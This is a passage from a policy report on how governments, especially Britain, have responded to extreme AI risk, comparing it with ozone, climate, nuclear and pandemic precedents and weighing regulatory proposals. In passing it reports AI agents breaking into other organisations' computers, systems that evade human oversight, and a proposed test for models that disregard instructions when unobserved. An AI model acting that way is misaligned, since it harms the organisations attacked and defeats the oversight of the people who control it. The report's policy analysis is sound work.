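Officials tend to keep working on a problem when it is part of their job, but the ministers in Seoul gave nobody the job of proposing thresholds. They did not name a country to write the first draft or an official to follow up with the others, and they set no date for a first version. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called the summits a natural venue for this work. But each host sets its own agenda, and once France had chosen other priorities, there was no other forum for the work.

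The companies that made pledges in Seoul are a useful comparison because each was responsible for its own safety framework. Twelve of the 20 published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A journalist can embarrass a company by naming it, whereas each of 27 governments can blame the others. The companies also had an easier task, since they did not have to agree with one another. Even so, the comparison suggests it mattered that no one was responsible for the governments' task.

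It matters less in Britain, where the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was clearly responsible for the AI law that the government promised in 2024.

### Britain's promised law

In opposition, Kyle had responded to the Bletchley Declaration by demanding binding requirements for companies that develop powerful AI and calling Rishi Sunak an "inaction man". Sunak thought Britain should not rush to regulate something it did not yet fully understand. By February 2024 his government accepted that all countries would "in time" want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but did not propose any.

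Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, the new government said it would establish "the appropriate legislation" but did not commit to a bill in that session. A year later, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, found that it had still not acted. By then Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was speaking of approaching technology companies with "a sense of humility" and the statecraft Britain had once reserved for other countries, because the companies were outspending the British state on innovation.

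Sociologists call this kind of gap between what organisations say and what they do decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the language and structures outsiders expect, while keeping their daily routines separate and avoiding close inspection. Nils Brunsson went further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), arguing that talk makes the opposite action easier. Politicians often face demands they cannot all meet, so they may satisfy one group with talk, which makes it easier to act as another group wants.

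In 2024 and 2025 the British government acknowledged the public's worries about AI in its language but made policy that suited investors. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it had to be "avoided at all costs". Meanwhile the government opened an office to speed up approvals for new products, replaced a leader of the competition regulator whose plans for growth it found too weak, and published an action plan for using AI more widely.

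Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing overseas investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. In that case, ministers may have meant what they promised and then found it expensive, which fits Downs's account better than Brunsson's. Supporting Brunsson's account would require evidence that the promise itself made it easier for ministers to delay, and nobody has produced any. Some official statements about AI also changed officials' daily work, since the AI Security Institute does test models.

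### Whether a statement calms people

Government recognition of a risk could make a rule less likely if it calms the public alarm that might have led to one. The American political scientist Murray Edelman made a similar argument about business regulation in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He thought that when legislators pass a reassuring law or create a new agency, the large and unorganised public relaxes and stops watching. In his view, the companies concerned keep watching because they are organised, so they get most of what they want when officials decide how to apply the law.

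The claim about companies is easy to believe of Britain, since lgonza found that ministers often met the AI industry. The claim about the public is much less certain, because in some cases an official statement gave critics something to quote. Kyle responded to Bletchley by demanding more. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned Sunak's government about the risks of moving too slowly. ControlAI later asked politicians to hold the government to its promise of binding regulation.

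But campaigners and think tanks are organised groups, and Edelman was writing about the unorganised public. Testing his idea on AI would mean finding out whether ordinary people worried less after Bletchley or the King's Speech, and whether their demands for a law weakened as a result. Without such evidence, the claim that recognition relieves the pressure to act remains a conjecture.

The text signed in Delhi never acknowledged extreme risk, so it can hardly show what acknowledging it does to the public either. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that America's signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved", Khaleej Times reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was less critical, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying he wanted countries to build on them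 with binding ones.

### A new president

The 2024 election is enough to explain why Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The order required developers to report on their largest training runs, which Trump did not want, and he ended the requirement on his first day in office. Three weeks later in Paris, his vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

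The change spread beyond Washington because the United States had been behind much of the earlier diplomacy. The G7's code of conduct relied heavily on promises companies had made to Biden's White House, according to Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI. Kraus thinks foreign leaders who wanted to ease disputes with Trump over trade and defence also had a reason not to press him on AI.

Elsewhere, changes of government have had mixed effects, and can revive an acknowledgement as well as end it. Britain has had three prime ministers since Bletchley. Keir Starmer promised a law more firmly than Rishi Sunak had, but did not pass one. Andy Burnham, who took over in July 2026, has spoken about the danger far more often than Starmer did. Positions can also shift without a change of leader, as when France turned against binding rules under the same president.

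The form of the original measure also affects how much survives. Biden's reporting duty was imposed by executive order, so Trump could cancel it with a signature. The EU's AI Act was a law, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 even though Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause. That same year, the European Commission withdrew a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, which was still only a proposal. Parts of Biden's order survived elsewhere. California and New York use the same computing threshold in their laws, and in June 2026 Trump asked companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models.

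### New names for the institutes

Days after the Paris summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

People who had welcomed Bletchley saw the British change as a retreat, and for some subjects it was. The institute announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. Neither of these is an extreme risk, and the institute continued its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. It signed a memorandum with its Canadian counterpart in 2025 and tested models jointly with other institutes. In 2026 it found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin,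 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In a letter of 29 November 2026, it warned a prime minister about AI that people cannot control, a danger that a purely cosmetic safety body would probably have dropped first.

The American institute outlasted Biden's order, and American agencies were still reviewing new models in September 2026. Renaming the institutes may have protected them, since ministers who disliked talk of safety could keep funding tests in the name of security or innovation. This is a guess, but it fits what happened in both countries. It also suggests that a government's stated priorities are a poor guide to what its testers are doing.

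### What came back in 2026

Downs thought that the agencies and programmes set up during a period of alarm usually remain after the public loses interest, and that attention can return suddenly. Similarly, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Paris that a major security incident might make AI risks more prominent again.

Agents from several AI companies broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, and loss of control returned to British policy within months. On 12 October the government said it would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from autonomous systems that "evade human oversight" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ministers had used that phrase in Seoul in May 2024 but left it out in Paris. The government also began to look at how companies might report near misses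 and how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

The government then quietly proposed a new clause for the bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, a cyber security bill will have given Britain some of the powers it promised in 2024.

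Ministers still disagree about going further. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to settle how strict the rules should be and which risks they should cover. On 6 December, six days after Burnham's warning about a tipping point, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). His position may be compatible with the new clause, which gives ministers a power they can choose to use and does not require companies to submit every model. But the sequence resembles the one Downs described, because within a week of the prime minister's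 warning a colleague was stressing how hard it would be to act on it.

Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law. Officials also worry, Constantin reports, that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. Britain first responded to the danger by setting up an institute that depends on the companies' goodwill, and the risk of losing that goodwill now gives officials a reason to avoid regulation.

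The fear of losing access is reasonable. British testers lost access to new American models for 17 days in September at the White House's request, although Britain had passed no law. This weakens Reynolds's argument, since avoiding regulation did not secure the access he wants to protect. He also said that no single country could pass such a law. California, a single state, has made developers publish and follow safety frameworks, but many of the leading developers are based there. The EU can fine them because its market is so large. Britain has neither advantage to the same degree.

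Liam Byrne, the committee chair who had questioned Burnham, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds would be right only if a company chose to lose its British customers rather than accept a requirement to undergo tests it already allows voluntarily, or if the American government forbade it to comply.

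## What followed when governments recognised other extreme dangers

Britain's reluctance to turn its warning about AI into a law has precedents. After governments recognised several other dangers that could kill huge numbers of people, they took between about two years and nearly two decades to set binding limits. States have dealt with most of the danger in only one of the four cases below, the thinning of the ozone layer.

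| | Ozone loss | Climate change | Atomic weapons | Pandemics (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | UN convention, May 1992 | Declaration by the US, UK and Canada, November 1945 | Top of the official risk assessment from 2005, and of the public register from 2008 |
| First major binding limit | Montreal Protocol, after 2½ years | Kyoto Protocol, after 5½ years | Partial test ban, after nearly 18 years | None; only a duty to plan, from 2004 |
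| The danger since | Ozone layer recovering | Carbon dioxide emissions up by about 70% | About 70,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 now | COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain |

Three years after the Bletchley Declaration, no treaty limits frontier AI. Governments have already taken longer than they did to agree on limits for ozone-depleting chemicals, but not yet longer than they did for greenhouse gases or nuclear weapons.

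### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985, states adopted the Vienna Convention, promising research and "appropriate measures" but accepting no limits, much as states later did for AI at Bletchley. But the Vienna conference also asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to prepare a protocol on CFCs, for adoption in 1987 if possible, whereas the ministers who promised AI risk thresholds in Seoul gave nobody a comparable task.

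Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, and the signatories called their limits "precautionary measures".

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) covers five CFCs and three related gases used to fight fires. For each group, a country multiplied the weight of each gas by a score for how much ozone it destroys, then added the results. For example, a country that used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (score 1.0) and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (score 0.8) in 1986 would have a baseline of 14,000, which it could not exceed from July 1989. The limit fell to 80% of the baseline (11,200) in July 1993 and to 50% (7,000) in July 1998. The country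 could choose which gases in a group to cut.

The negotiators also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing the gases from non-members within a year. From 1993, a member's exports to non-members counted against its own allowance. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years. Expert panels would review the science at least every four years. If members then failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption could tighten the limits for all members, including those that had voted against.

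In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to end CFC use altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The current treaty, set out in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, also covers some of the gases that replaced CFCs. Countries have stopped using about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

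### Climate

The UN climate convention of May 1992 copied this method. It first set a general aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. In 1995 its members gave themselves two years to negotiate a protocol with numerical targets, and they met the deadline with the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997. In it, industrial countries promised to bring their emissions about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–12.

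Like the ozone negotiators, the climate negotiators had a deadline and a forum, and they produced a binding treaty, but world emissions kept rising. Five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the protocol. The Montreal Protocol also had looser rules for developing countries, but they used few CFCs at the time. China was already the second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide in 1997 and had no target under Kyoto.

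Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Trump has withdrawn the United States from the agreement twice. The world emitted about 22.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 1992 and about 38 billion in 2025.

Recognition still seems to have done some good. Governments that took climate change seriously subsidised solar panels until they became cheap, and UN projections of warming this century have fallen from 3–3.5°C in 2015 to about 2.8°C under current policies. Nobody knows exactly how much of that fall is due to the treaties.

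### The bomb

On 15 November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against atomic weapons, and that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" on using them. The three governments had worked on the bomb together, so they knew of the danger from their own work. At their suggestion, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution, in January 1946.

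Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the American group that worked out a plan that spring. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The group concluded that inspection alone would fail, because if countries could run their own uranium mines and plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each country intended to do with the material. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country that mined uranium itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and perhaps a year's warning.

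Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that states should ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. Each side proposed an order that left the other exposed. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Baruch's additions made agreement harder, but Stalin was already building a bomb and may well have rejected any version.

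The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to the first major limit, a ban on testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. Later treaties helped to cut the arsenals by more than 80% from their peak, although the last one limiting American and Russian weapons expired in February 2026. No country has used an atomic weapon in war since 1945. Treaties, deterrence and luck may all have contributed, but historians cannot tell how much each mattered.

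### Influenza

The British government recognised the danger of pandemic influenza better than almost any government has recognised extreme AI risk, judged by the five questions at the start of this report. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year and could kill 750,000 people. That is about a one in four chance over a decade. The health department was responsible for preparing, and it had a national strategy. But Hallett (2024), the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

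The 2019 risk assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and an outbreak of a new disease, modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, that killed 200. Officials had not included a scenario in which a new disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza. The director of the secretariat that produced the assessments told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Experts across the West had also advised that influenza was the greatest threat. Hallett accepts that influenza still is, but argues that SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

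The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading through Britain, and it set out how to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Hancock told the inquiry that planning to cope with the spread instead of stopping it was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. If he is right, it would also have served Britain badly in a severe influenza pandemic. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

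Officials had plenty of warning. In February 2016 they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS in Exercise Alice and listed 12 actions, including a study of how South Korea had contained the disease and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and neither the study nor the comparison was finished. That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. They found that Britain's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". But the exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, so they could not practise stopping it early.

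Theresa May, then prime minister, and her colleagues discussed pandemic influenza in February 2017 and agreed that officials should consider more radical ways to control transmission. The board that ministers created to do the work left this out of its plan. The ministers' committee never met again. The board went a year without meeting until November 2019, when its members noted that they needed to "re-invigorate" it. It next met on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China.

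South Korea and Taiwan, which had suffered from MERS and SARS, could quickly expand testing and trace people's contacts in 2020. Britain's specialist units for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds, and Public Health England, the agency in charge of testing, had never planned to test the whole population. Hallett thinks paying for such capacity beforehand would clearly have been worthwhile, given the pandemic's public cost of more than £376 billion. However, South Korea and Taiwan had learned from real outbreaks, and the inquiry's evidence suggests that British officials learned much less from simulated ones.

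UK ministers replaced the 2011 pandemic strategy on 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK Government promises services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft bill covering many kinds of pathogen. The new strategy followed the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It covers more diseases than the old one and puts more emphasis on stopping them. But the government states in the strategy that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic, and the document does not set out who would do what.

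Mengesha and colleagues take this case as a warning for AI. A government that worries about AI-assisted cyber-attacks could repeat both forms of the British mistake. It might have no plan for a model that escapes its developer, and its plan for cyber-attacks might cover only repairing the damage.

### Nathan Sears and the great powers

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to all humanity. It compares the attempt to control atomic energy in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–72, and AI since 2014, according to the abstract reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

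Sears built on securitisation theory. He argued that no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the most powerful states. Their leaders hear two competing stories, one about a threat to humanity and one about a threat to the nation. Sears thought three things decide which story wins:

- how stable the balance of power is
- which groups at home have the influence to persuade the public
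- what the leaders themselves believe about the threat

Agreement fails when leaders fear the other country more than they fear the danger.

Sears's theory fits 1946 well. American and Soviet leaders could both see what the bomb did, but neither trusted the other to follow through if it acted first. The theory also partly fits biological weapons. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and the powers agreed on a ban three years later. The Soviet Union then signed the ban and secretly expanded its programme. The theory explains why the powers reached an agreement, but nobody could verify that agreement, and it did not remove the danger.

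Explaining failed negotiations by rivalry risks circular reasoning, because a failed negotiation can look like evidence of rivalry. The three conditions reduce this risk, since a historian can look for them in the period before the talks ended. But three detailed cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The case on AI also ends before the *Statement on AI Risk* and the Bletchley Declaration, so it offers little evidence of what governments do after they jointly recognise the danger.

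Other scholars accept that these efforts failed but explain the failure differently. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears's work on the bomb. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, stresses that people in the 1940s disagreed about whether the bomb was an existential threat, and suggests the same may be true of AI. The argument over Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings in September fits that description. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find earlier explanations unconvincing and look instead at how warnings about humanity's survival change people's sense of time by suggesting that the future could end. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, is closer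 to Sears. He thinks the rival powers' habits of military thinking supported deterrence intellectually and obscured the alternative, and that better relations between them have to come first.

### What four cases can show

The four cases are a biased sample because they are all famous. They leave out false alarms and dangers that governments handled quietly. They are also not independent, since the climate negotiators copied the ozone treaty. Influenza, unlike AI, is a natural hazard that no company sells, and the British case concerns one government's planning, not an agreement between states.

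In all four cases, governments recognised the danger first, so the cases can't show whether binding action would have come without recognition, only that recognition did not guarantee it. With five plausible reasons for four outcomes, almost any reason can be made to fit. The comparison below can help identify where AI is likely to be difficult, but it can't give odds of success.

### Whether AI resembles ozone

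Substitutes for CFCs helped a great deal in protecting the ozone layer, although many were not ready for sale in 1987. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had said that it could develop replacements within about five years if there was a market, and the treaty created one. For AI, narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting the shape of proteins, can replace general models for some purposes. The full equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a very capable model that reliably stays under human control. Rules might push companies to look for one, but they would have a much less clear idea of what to look for than chemists did in 1987.

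A handful of companies build frontier AI models, on chips from even fewer suppliers, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. This small number of producers is AI's strongest resemblance to the ozone case, but it may not last, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy and send them far more easily than they could reproduce a chemical factory.

CFCs were also easy to measure. In 2018 scientists sampling the air noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been falling. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026) argues that governments take climate change more seriously than AI partly because thermometers and satellites make it visible, while nobody can yet reliably test whether a highly capable AI system shares its makers' aims. Regulators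 can measure computing power, but it is a poor guide to danger. Still, good measurement is not enough, since carbon dioxide emissions rose for decades while states measured the gas precisely.

The cost of acting on AI depends on what governments ask for. Testing models and reporting incidents is cheap, and countries could probably agree on those measures as they did on CFCs. Halting the development of more powerful models would be much more expensive for the companies that have invested in them. But a halt would be easier than cutting emissions in one respect, because people could keep using the AI models they have and would lose only the benefits of later ones, whereas cutting emissions means giving up coal and oil they already depend on. A halt would become harder with each new model that people come to rely on.

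AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the rivalry it creates between countries. The Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol in December 1987, when the Cold War was easing but not over. Rivals can cooperate on a danger if neither expects it to help win a war. American and Chinese leaders expect AI to bring military and economic power, so they face the racing problem that Tan describes. Disagreement over the order of steps, which defeated the Baruch Plan, could also prevent an agreement on AI. A country that stops training before inspections begin has to trust the other in the meantime.

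The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so that countries could not profit by staying out. It exempted non-members that obeyed the limits and supplied data to prove it. The United States similarly restricts China's access to advanced chips, but it has not told China what limits on AI, if any, would restore that access.

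## What a plan has to contain, and how current proposals compare

The American chip controls list products, licences and penalties, but state no condition for ending the controls. A measure can be well drafted in most respects and still lack the one part that determines whether it works. Imagining the person who has to carry out the measure is a good way to find the missing part.

### Eight questions for whoever has to act

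If a British civil servant learned that a developer's new model had started to design its own successor, she would immediately have eight questions. Governments have already failed to answer each of them, for AI or for some other danger.

1. What outcome does the government want? Britain's influenza planners aimed to cope with a pandemic, not to stop it.
2. Who acts? Nobody had the job of drafting the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.
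3. Under which power? The AI Security Institute has none over developers.
4. With what money? Canada and Australia budgeted far less for their institutes than Britain did.
5. By when? Britain's promised AI law had no date.
6. On which trigger? Burnham named none when he warned of a tipping point.
7. How does anyone check compliance? The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons.
8. When do the measures end? This is what the American chip controls lack.

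The answers depend on one another. If the civil servant has a trigger but no legal power, she can only ask the company to cooperate. Without a trigger, a minister must decide on the day whether to use the power, under pressure from the company's lawyers and with little time to judge the evidence. Compliance checks and end conditions matter most when a plan restrains somebody who would rather carry on, as every ambitious plan for AI does.

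### Testing and defences

British ministers want to test frontier models more thoroughly and make the country more resilient. By the end of November 2026 they had announced £700 million for this. They assume the danger will grow slowly enough for testers to detect it and defenders to respond. They also assume that American and Chinese companies will build the models whatever Britain does, and that Britain therefore gains more from staying close to the developers than from regulating them.

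The main objection is that defenders may not keep up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence wins in the end, there will probably be a period when AI can attack a hospital's computers and nobody has secured them. Securing those computers also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre.

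Ministers can reply that the money is useful in any case, because a hospital that can withstand an attack by an AI agent can also withstand one by a criminal gang. Nobody has to believe that AI could cause extinction to vote for the spending. This is a good reason to fund defences under every other plan too. The approach is a sensible but partial response to misuse, and it works against loss of control only if somebody else is controlling the developers.

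### Mandatory risk assessment

In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called for regulators with enough technical skill and legal authority to act quickly. They wanted developers to be required to assess a model's risks before training it and again before releasing it. They also wanted requirements that tighten automatically when models reach agreed levels of capability and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it.

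The plan assumes that tests can reveal dangerous capabilities in time. Each government can begin by hiring regulators at home, so rival states do not need to agree at the outset. The plan calls for far more money for regulators than almost any government was planning to spend, and for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

A risk assessment is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In *Taking control*, a paper written for the 2023 Bletchley summit, Andrea Miotti (2025), the head of ControlAI, attacked companies' own safety policies on this ground. Testers would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, and reliable tests for all of them, but they have none of these. People also keep discovering abilities in models that millions already use.

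The plan's best answer is the automatic tightening. A company that writes its own policy can decide that an ambiguous result is good enough, whereas a regulator with a rule agreed in advance has less room to do so. This doesn't help with a danger that no test detects. But a regulator that catches half the dangerous models is better than one that doesn't test, provided that nobody mistakes a pass for proof of safety. The EU's AI Act already makes assessment compulsory for the most capable models, so this plan has come closer to law than any other that goes beyond defence.

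### Proof of safety before development

If regulators have to prove that a model is dangerous, they will usually fail when nobody understands the model. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do. American reactor designers must show that they expect serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Under the proposal, the regulator would list the risks and set a limit on the probability of each, and a company could proceed only after showing that it would stay below every limit. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for loss of control and for biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for large-scale misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

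These figures are only illustrations, and a regulator would still have much to settle. For example, the paper's table does not specify whether the limit applies to a model, a company or a year. If it applied to each model, and companies built 50 models that were each at the limit, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 1 in 2,000, assuming the risks were independent.

Developers could offer evidence from a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. One suggested test starts with 100 models that give identical answers. An unknown number of them will disregard instructions if they infer that they are not being watched. The developer must identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. Regulators would also look at a company's security, safety culture and emergency preparations.

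Hardly any applicant could pass. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that in 2024 researchers studying the inner workings of models had found nothing that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that there were few mathematical guarantees for frontier systems. A strict regulator would refuse every application, which amounts to a halt, while a lenient one would accept made-up numbers. Reactor engineers, by contrast, can draw on decades of records of pump and valve failures.

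Supporters can reply that if nobody can show a system is safe, that is a reason not to build it. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights and were reassured when those flights landed safely. The AI break-ins of summer 2026 also ended without a death, but that is little evidence that the next ones will. The reply is persuasive for the most dangerous systems. But a country that adopted the rule alone would hold back its own companies while foreign ones continued, so the plan needs either a long national lead or rivals who accept the same rule.

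### An international halt

Some campaigners want to stop the race itself. In his 2023 paper, Miotti proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. A single international laboratory would be exempt. It would study how to control powerful AI and would maintain a "kill switch" for halting development or withdrawing a model, with regular drills to see how long this took. Before the Bletchley summit, he said an adequate result would require governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of frontier models. They did neither. ControlAI still campaigns for an international ban, now on a "trust but verify" basis.

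The most detailed version is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. They assume that the United States and China would sign if their leaders understood the danger, that neither would trust the other after signing, and that together they could persuade or pressure almost every other country to join.

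The limits apply to the computing power that goes into training:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For further training of a model that already exists, the ban starts at 10²³.

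People could keep using today's models. But the ban starts at a hundredth of California's threshold, a level that several models released by 2025 had already exceeded.

Inspectors can enforce such limits because they can count hardware. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the links between machines among the things they could measure. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. Someone cheating with a cluster of exactly 16, running at full capacity, could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

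Better methods would undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴, without needing permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Its drafters call this "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the limits last.

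They also acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain surveillance powers that an authoritarian could abuse. They answer that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence, which would be worse.

Enforcement raises a harder problem. If sanctions fail, the draft lets states use cyber weapons or air strikes against a facility that is developing superintelligence. A mistaken strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that written rules would make force a last resort and subject it to review. However, the council that would review it initially has only the United States and China as members. Because it decides by consensus, it could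 hardly rule against either of them, though it could judge a strike on a third country.

The United States and China are unlikely to sign a binding AI treaty next year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route that begins with both countries promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and each tracking its own chips. They would then open secure communication channels, warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together before negotiating binding limits. Trump and Xi have already set up a channel for AI incidents, so the early steps are more realistic than the treaty.

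### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its bleak forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which things go better. The group recommends this scenario, which it calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of reaching it in about 2030. The lead author, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI on the present course, and that the problem is probably solvable with enough time.

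The two countries would begin by declaring where their computing power is. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the whole world would then stop training new models for a while and resume under common rules after long negotiations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres, and use them to research how to make smarter systems safe.

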